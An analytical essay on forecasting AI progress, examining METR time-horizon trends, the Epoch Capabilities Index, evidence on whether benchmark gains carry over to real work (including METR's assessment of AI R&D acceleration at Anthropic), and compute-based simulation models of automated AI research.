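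The trend in time horizons may not continue beyond the longest tasks tested. Horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in AI if a one-year project is hardly more difficult than a one-month one. They could also stall while AI improves steadily, because long projects may require something that short ones don't, such as noticing after three months that the plan was wrong. The existing tasks are too short to show which is more likely.

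In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. We would need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Everything we can plot is related to capability but not identical to it, so the plotted curve may have a different shape from the underlying progress.

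I think that's right about claims of acceleration in "capability", but many forecasts need less. 

A forecaster can extrapolate the horizon directly to predict when AI will complete month-long software tasks, provided the tasks stay comparable. The objection matters more when someone uses the horizon as a proxy for general ability or for the ability to transform an economy.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

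Epoch AI's main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. In its basic form,

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all three from a table of scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks together. This also lets the index continue after the best models have outgrown an old benchmark.

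The units have no meaning outside the index. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving a. Someone therefore has to choose the zero point and the unit size. A gap between two models corresponds to a change in the odds of success. If a is 0.1, for example, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a score from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. Nguyen and Fithian say that not anchoring the index to human times lets it cover many more benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

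The index and METR's time horizons both show rapid progress. The index doesn't need human completion times, so mistakes in METR's timing can't have produced the index's trend. Its support is therefore independent of those mistakes, though not necessarily of other errors.

Other errors could affect both measures, because they cover many of the same models, and developers train those models to do well on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found broadly similar trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though the results for each were noisy. *Against the METR graph*, published in the AI news publication Transformer, objects that many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that leading companies train heavily for all of them.

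Epoch AI's own findings give this objection some support. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that developers' recent training has not focused on, though there was too little earlier data to be confident. Agreement among the three measures is good evidence that AI has improved faster at checkable tasks, but little evidence that it has done so at other tasks.

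Capability measures sometimes agree only because one is derived from the other, and such agreement isn't evidence. The horizons listed on Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page come directly from METR, so they are not a second measurement. Some forecasters also convert index scores into time horizons using the past relation between the two, which guarantees that they match over the period used for the conversion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that horizons converted this way are far longer than those OpenAI and Google measured on internal work.

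### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR's older tasks could reliably measure, to a 2,000-hour one takes about seven doublings (2,000/16 = 125, and 2⁷ = 128). How long those doublings take depends on the curve.

Seven more doublings would take about 25 months if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, or about 49 months if they go back to doubling every seven months.

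In a superexponential curve, the doublings themselves get shorter. Suppose the first takes 3.6 months and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last. The time needed for n doublings is then

3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 36 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

Seven doublings take about 19 months. As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time for n doublings approaches 36 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

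An infinite horizon would mean that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. That might happen if long projects need the same skills as shorter ones, such as planning and correcting mistakes, and the AI had mastered them. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite is very sensitive to the assumptions. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours at about 22 months, only three months later, but doesn't become infinite until month 72.

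A logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential one, then slows as it approaches a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + (K/16 − 1) × e^(−rt))

The table sets r so that the horizon initially grows as fast as it would with 3.6-month doublings, and tries two ceilings.

| Curve | Horizon after 6 months (hours) | After 12 months | After 24 months | Months to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
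| Doubling every 7 months | 29 | 53 | 172 | 49 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 51 | 161 | 1,625 | 25 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 53 | 230 | 22,000 | 19 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 4,000 hours | 51 | 157 | 1,174 | 29 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 50 | 145 | 640 | Never |

The four curves that start by doubling every 3.6 months are within 6% of one another after six months, but after two years the highest is more than thirty times the lowest.

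The starting horizon affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. A 40-hour horizon, about the working week reported in November 2026, would reach 2,000 hours in 20 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in 40 months if it doubled every seven. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings if the 80% horizon is five times shorter, which delays those dates by 8 and 16 months respectively.

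METR prefers the exponential curve, which fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The hyperbola also becomes infinite at a finite date. METR rejects the logistic curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. A logistic curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling would show almost no slowing at 16 hours.

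Later data haven't settled the question. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves gave similar values for the past but very different forecasts, and they predicted observations left out of the fit almost equally well. Even if one curve had clearly predicted best, that would have been only modest evidence about the future, because leaving out single observations mostly tests interpolation.

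The shorter doubling times of recent years could mean that growth is speeding up continuously, or that it switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that the speed-up is temporary, because companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their compute, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can't keep growing faster than total compute. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 still equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

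The curves would probably take more than a year to diverge enough to tell apart from one model's result. Under Time Horizon 1.1, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so a twofold difference between curves is about the size of the measurement error for one model. The accelerating curve would be twice as high as the steady 3.6-month curve after about 15 months, only about four months before it reached 2,000 hours. The logistic curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling would fall to half the steady curve after about 22 months. Comparing several models on the same tasks could reveal the difference sooner, because many of the errors are shared and cancel out.

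That comparison requires tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and timing people on them quickly becomes impractical. METR usually times about four attempts at each task. Four attempts at a single 2,000-hour task would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the 2,529 hours that contractors spent on all the tasks in the original study. A project made of a thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't substitute, because METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Forecasters will therefore have to rely on estimated human times at the lengths where the curves differ most, and an estimation error that grows with task length could look like a change in the trend.

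## AI in use: whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can score most of them. Real jobs often start with a vague goal, and it may take months to find out whether someone did them well. A forecaster who uses test scores to predict how AI will change the economy therefore needs to know how much of a gain on tests carries over to ordinary work.

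### Timing developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known early test in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks on software they maintained, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI models were already improving quickly on coding benchmarks at the time, but that progress had not made these developers faster.

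The METR study's finding of a slowdown is now out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the slowdown was believable for models from a few months earlier but much harder to believe for newer ones, and warned against citing the result even three months later.

METR then repeated the study with newer tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), recent models speed developers up materially, but the study's method no longer works well. The measured speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. One participant in the original trial had also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

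Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. Suppose a developer working alone would need an hour for each of four jobs, but instead has four agents do them in parallel over two hours. Each job takes twice as long, yet the developer finishes twice as many per hour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure the output of a whole research organisation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

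METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained AECI points between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they gained them afterward.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Central estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
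| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The index's arbitrary units don't affect the comparison, because changing the unit would multiply both slopes by the same number. But the comparison assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. This is harder to check now that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

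The lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

A single jump could also look like faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data on public models alone could fit a one-off gain from Anthropic's Mythos model followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation much less plausible. But the forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. Someone who extrapolates at 1.9 times the old rate instead of 1.63 may be treating part of a one-off gain as permanent growth.

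METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that anyone who doubts AI's role has to accept that progress became easier for some other reason, such as the gains from reinforcement learning.

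If METR is right about the cause, AI has sped up a difficult kind of real work, and by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
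2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, labour must therefore rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace, the gain in labour has to grow, and may now be around tenfold.

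This depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour had an exponent of one third instead of one half, step 2 would require 8 to 27 times the labour.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the estimate. But the 2025 trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

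### How much the redactions matter

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the faster progress to AI. Readers can therefore examine the case for faster progress in AECI, but have to trust METR's judgement about what caused it.

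There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free computing credits, and it disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

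Even full publication would not show how well AECI reflects ordinary work, because AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. AI may be helping Anthropic to build models whose test scores improve faster than their performance on work that nobody has specified clearly. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

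### The length of tasks inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said its agents did three days' work for every day its researchers worked, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

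OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported more uneven results. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). These figures are compatible with the September announcement, since an agent can sometimes finish a three-day task and still fail many three-hour ones.

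Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. At 80% reliability, the time horizons derived from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Another of Naam's comparisons uses the best model available on 1 September instead of matching models. That model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

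A large ratio can correspond to a fairly short delay if growth is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work is about 18 months behind the benchmark if benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost three years behind if they double every seven months.

### Three objections to the comparison

Naam discusses three objections. The first is that the index may be the wrong measure. Naam derives the benchmark horizons from a past relation between index scores and METR's results, and that relation may have changed. But METR's own results suggest a gap of similar size. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and their 80% horizon is five times shorter, then the 80% horizon is about eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The objection is stronger against the 26.7-hour figure, which is more than three times the eight-hour estimate.

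The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and it has not published comparable data. Such a lead could partly explain the ratios of 133 and 177, if the best model in that comparison came from Anthropic. The lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's models with their own benchmark results. Anthropic's models might still have a smaller gap between benchmark results and real work, but showing that would require data from Anthropic.

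The most serious objection is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to use a file it can't open. A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. The table assumes that impossible tasks are equally common at every task length and that the model's true 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon.

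| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success rate needed on the others | How much shorter the measured 80% horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | No change |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 times |
| 15% | 94% | 5 times |
| 19% | 99% | 32 times |
| 20% | 100% | No horizon, however good the model |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone could produce almost all of the 33-fold gap, but it would not explain OpenAI's result on longer tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes) would have a 50% horizon of about 33 hours and should complete about 89% of feasible three-hour tasks. With 19% of tasks impossible, it would complete 72% overall, well above the 46% that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

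Impossible tasks are probably more common among long tasks, so they could explain more of the difference. The two OpenAI figures together still suggest a real gap, which is smaller at 50% reliability than at 80%. A curve drawn through both figures gives an internal 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about one-fifteenth of 33 hours.

### Work that needs judgement

The gap between benchmark gains and real work may be largest where success is hard to define. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on such work alongside the longer tasks in METR's new time-horizon suite. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

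The models had still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. The grades show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because nobody knows how large the gap between them is. Matt Putz, who worked on the tests, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

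The division of work at OpenAI fits these results. The company says its agents can complete well-defined tasks that take a few days, but people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. This division may reflect caution as well as the agents' limits. Either way, a forecast based only on coding tasks leaves out these parts of research.

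### Organisations as the limit

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

Benchmark scores could keep rising while other work changes slowly, because the scores come largely from the kinds of work that are easiest to improve. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding much more easily than its choice of research direction, and benchmark designers also prefer tasks with checkable answers.

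The way organisations work also limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose half the time in a project goes on tasks that AI can do, and the rest on approvals, physical trials and negotiations. Even if AI does its half instantly, the project is only twice as fast. A more capable model won't speed it up further until someone changes the other half, which may require new company procedures and sometimes new laws.

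The economic evidence so far fits this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on total American productivity still appears small. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the latest models. The effect would also be small this early if the economy were simply a few years behind the benchmarks.

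In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with about six years at 12.5%, the middle of a range suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

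Slow organisational change is a stronger objection to forecasts of economic transformation than to forecasts of automated AI research. An AI company can reorganise its work around its own models much faster than a hospital can. If METR's assessment is right, at least one has already done so to some extent.

### A delay or a slower trend

The same evidence also fits a more optimistic view of extrapolation. Real work may be harder than benchmark work by a roughly constant factor, so AI reaches each level later but improves just as fast. In METR's original data, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, which were more like real work, but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's developer studies also first found a slowdown from using AI, then a speed-up within about a year. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding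 more often.

On this view, a forecaster can keep the benchmark trend and add a delay:

delay = T × log₂(benchmark horizon / real-work horizon)

T is the doubling time of the benchmark horizon. The ratio and the delay stay constant if real-work horizons double as fast as benchmark horizons, and both grow if real-work horizons double more slowly. The table starts from Naam's ratio of 33 and uses an assumed T of 3.6 months.

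| Time from now | Real-work horizon also doubles every 3.6 months | Real-work horizon doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 33 times shorter, 18 months behind | 33 times shorter, 18 months behind |
| 1 year | 33 times shorter, 18 months behind | 105 times shorter, 24 months behind |
| 2 years | 33 times shorter, 18 months behind | 333 times shorter, 30 months behind |

An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would grow to a 40-hour week in about 27 months at the faster rate and 55 months at the slower one.

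Naam argues that the gap is already widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short period for such a test. The horizon would grow 2.2-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months and 1.5-fold if it doubled every 7.2 months, and a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide that difference. The mix is likely to change because people give better agents harder work. If a three-hour task in October was more difficult than a three-hour task in June, the measured horizon would understate the improvement.

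To tell a constant delay from a growing one, companies would need to run every new model on the same fixed sample of real jobs. They would also need people to attempt those jobs, to measure how long the jobs take and find any that are impossible. Results at several levels of reliability would show whether the gap is closing at 50% but not at 80%. Finally, they would need to run the same models on METR's tests, so that the choice of models couldn't explain any difference in growth.

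Companies could measure a year or more of the trend now by running their 2025 models on today's sample, provided the newer models had not seen the solutions in training. Over a year, the two growth rates in the table differ by a factor of about three, which should be detectable if errors are smaller than twofold. For judgement-heavy work, experts could grade a mix of human and AI results on the same scale each year, without knowing which were which.

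Measuring organisational delay requires data on how long firms take to change the way they do a task after a model passes their own trials for it. If this delay stays roughly constant as AI takes on larger parts of a job, forecasters can add it to their predicted dates. If it grows, the economic effects will fall further behind the benchmarks.

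## Simulation models that turn compute into arrival dates

Trends in test scores and real work cover only tasks that AI can already attempt. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that this makes them a poor guide to anything more than a few years away. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation. In economics, Frey and Osborne made a similar mistake in 2013. They assumed that computers could take over only tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, which the success of deep learning soon showed was false.

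Erdil would rather start from resources, such as the computing power of the brain and the computing power available to AI developers. Forecasters can estimate these even for tasks no AI can yet do. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by age 30. The largest AI training runs passed that total around 2023 without producing human-level AI, so Erdil concludes that AI algorithms are still worse than the brain's.

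Erdil puts the upper limit on the compute needed to find better algorithms at 10⁴⁵ operations, the most that evolution could have used, and assumes that developers have already used up to 10³⁰. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between, a further thousandfold increase by 2030 has a 20% chance (3 in 15) of being enough. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can also make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

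The 20% depends on the even spread across orders of magnitude, which nobody has measured. Erdil also accepts that trends are often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent. Compute models are therefore most useful where there is no trend to extend, but they are also hardest to check there.

### Three models from 2020 to 2023

A compute model compares the effective compute developers will have each year with the amount a given level of AI requires. The forecast date is when supply reaches the requirement. Forecasters can project supply from past growth, but they need another way to estimate the requirement.

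Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. The most important assumption is which biological quantity to use. The compute a brain uses over a human lifetime and Erdil's upper limit for the compute used by evolution are 21 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 30 years to cover if compute grew fivefold a year.

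Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) based its compute estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes the approach as a game in which a judge reads scientific text until 90% sure whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, Epoch AI considers the AI as good at science as a human scientist. This assumes that an AI whose papers look like a scientist's can also do the scientist's work.

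The loss determines how much text the judge needs. The part of the loss above the floor, L − E, is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence, so

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × 2.2 / (L − E)

The slowdown is how many times more text people need than an ideal judge to tell a model's output from human writing. With the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss is 0.16 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need only about 14 tokens. For a model to write a 10,000-token paper that passes as human with a slowdown of 10, its loss has to come within 0.0022 of the floor, which takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. With a slowdown of 50, about 10³⁰ FLOP is enough. If compute grows fivefold each year, that difference amounts to more than five years. Epoch AI left the slowdown as a parameter for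 users to estimate.

The floor, E, is a bigger problem because its two published estimates differ by 0.13, about 60 times the 0.0022 margin in this example. Epoch AI forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

Davidson's takeoff model (2023) went back to a brain-based requirement but let AI speed up its own development. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate all of them than to automate 20%. That gap largely determines how quickly the feedback builds up. The model's original median arrival date was around 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, correcting some parameters brings it forward to around 2030.

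### The AI Futures Model

Forecasters now have direct evidence about how AI performs at coding and research, so newer models rely less on the brain. The most detailed is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. It has 33 parameters and repeats five steps:

1. Project the leading company's compute and staff.
2. Multiply training compute by algorithmic gains to get effective compute.
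3. Use effective compute to estimate what share of coding tasks AI can do, and how good its research taste is. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
4. Combine coding labour, research taste and compute for experiments to get the amount of research done.
5. Convert that research into better algorithms, which raise effective compute in the next round.

The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. At first the team derived this estimate from time horizons, and the forecast depended on it more than on almost anything else. METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

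| Model | How it sets the requirement | Assumption that matters most | Median when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Compute needed to train a brain-like system | Which biological quantity to use | 2050, transformative AI |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Loss at which AI papers pass for human ones | Indistinguishable output means equal competence | 2033, transformative AI |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Brain-based, with AI speeding up research | Gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks | About 2040, human-level AI |
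| AI Futures Model (2025) | Time horizons, later coding speed-up and revenue | How fast horizons grow with effective compute | Late 2029, Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) |

The team has revised its forecasts several times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median had moved to November 2027.

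### One run, from compute to a date

Kwa's forecast of 99% automation of AI research uses a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. It is small enough to follow through a single run. It has two main equations:

growth rate of S = k × (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / H)^v

C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, and C × S is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and H is the effective compute at which f is one half. The constant k sets the starting growth rate. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research depends on labour and compute, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and v measures how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows.

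The term L / (1 − f) reflects Amdahl's law, the limit set by work that AI can't do. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the remaining quarter, so each of those tasks gets four times as much human labour.

The run below uses values within Kwa's ranges: α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.65 and v = 0.4. In this run, AI can do a third of research tasks in January 2026, when algorithmic efficiency is growing fivefold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold a year, gradually slowing. The number of researchers doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year.

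| January | Compute (2026 = 1) | Algorithmic efficiency (2026 = 1) | Effective compute (2026 = 1) | Research tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 2027 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 12 | 57% |
| 2028 | 6.8 | 20 | 130 | 78% |
| 2029 | 18 | 85 | 1,500 | 90% |
| 2030 | 35 | 320 | 11,000 | 95% |
| 2031 | 69 | 990 | 69,000 | 98% |
| 2032 | 135 | 2,800 | 380,000 | 98.8% |

The share reaches 99% in March 2032, a few months before Kwa's median.

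Kwa makes the structural assumption that all research tasks follow a single S-curve. If a tenth of the tasks instead need the kind of judgement AI is still bad at, and automating them takes a million times more effective compute, AI reaches 99% automation in the second half of 2037, more than five years later than with the single curve. Everything else stays the same in this comparison, including the starting share of one-third.

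The two runs would be hard to tell apart at first. In January 2027, AI can do 57% of tasks in the original run and 55% in the altered one. The gap reaches about eight percentage points in 2029, which might be detectable if anyone could measure the share of tasks that precisely. The figure of a million is invented, but Kinniment and colleagues' tests of evaluation design and philosophical grading give some reason to expect a group of harder tasks.

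### When AI speeds up AI research

In all the recent models, better AI does more research, which produces better AI. How much this feedback matters depends on whether labour or compute limits research. In the run above, if automation no longer adds to research labour, the result arrives only eight months later, in November 2032. The effect is small because α is 0.2. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI, but this multiplies research output by 100^0.2, or about 2.5.

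If α were 0.5, the same automation would speed up research tenfold. Kwa's range for α, labour's share of research output, is 0.12 to 0.35, so a value of 0.5 would reflect a different view of how AI research works. People who expect compute for experiments to remain the bottleneck think adding more labour will soon stop helping much. Others expect AI researchers to find ways to run experiments with less compute or switch to ideas that need less of it.

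Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* isolates the feedback by holding compute constant and letting AI labour rise in proportion to software. A simple version is

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

where λ is the strength of the return to labour. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, so a small difference between the two can decide whether the model produces an explosion.

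In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, better research taste alone produced accelerating growth in 38% of simulations with Eli Lifland's parameters. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. The team was even more uncertain about the benefits of labour, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

Data could narrow these ranges, but people did almost all AI research until 2025. Researchers have observed how progress responds to more staff and compute, but have little evidence of how it responds when AI does half the work, let alone 99%. Errors in estimating the automated share also matter more as that share rises. Mistaking 98% for 99% doubles the estimated labour on each remaining task, whereas mistaking 33% for 34% hardly changes it.

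METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic supplied one of the first measurements from a company with substantial automation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to derive an AI-driven speed-up in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, they had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

### Whether compute can keep growing

Compute growth contributes more to progress in Kwa's model than feedback does, though feedback gets most of the attention. If compute stops growing in January 2029 and the run is otherwise unchanged, AI can still do about 97% of research tasks by 2034, but it doesn't reach 99% until the 2050s because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Compute growth is unlikely to stop completely, but it could well slow.

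The supply of chips is one limit on the growth of training compute. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year while the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold, the share used by the largest training run would double every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years. If training runs didn't get longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and reaching 100% would take about 13 years.

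Money is another limit. Capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and two more tenfold increases would take it to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Better chips reduce the spending needed for a given amount of compute, and AI revenue could pay for part of it. Forecasters disagree about which way to revise their assumptions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and staff to slow (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In the August update, Brendan Halstead expected more investment than the model's December 2025 projections allowed for.

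Data centres also need electricity, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build, so companies can't fix a shortage in 2028 with orders placed that year. These lead times make supply over the next couple of years easier to predict, because it depends largely on projects already under way. An early AI-driven speed-up in software research would therefore run mainly on hardware planned before it began.

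*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much a slowdown would matter. Its result that horizons grow in proportion to compute depends on the assumption that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress.

In 2025, OpenAI projected that its compute would grow at about the past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. Under that projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further behind, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

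Those dates already look too late. The 50% horizon had reached about 40 hours by November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A later slowdown could still delay more demanding milestones.

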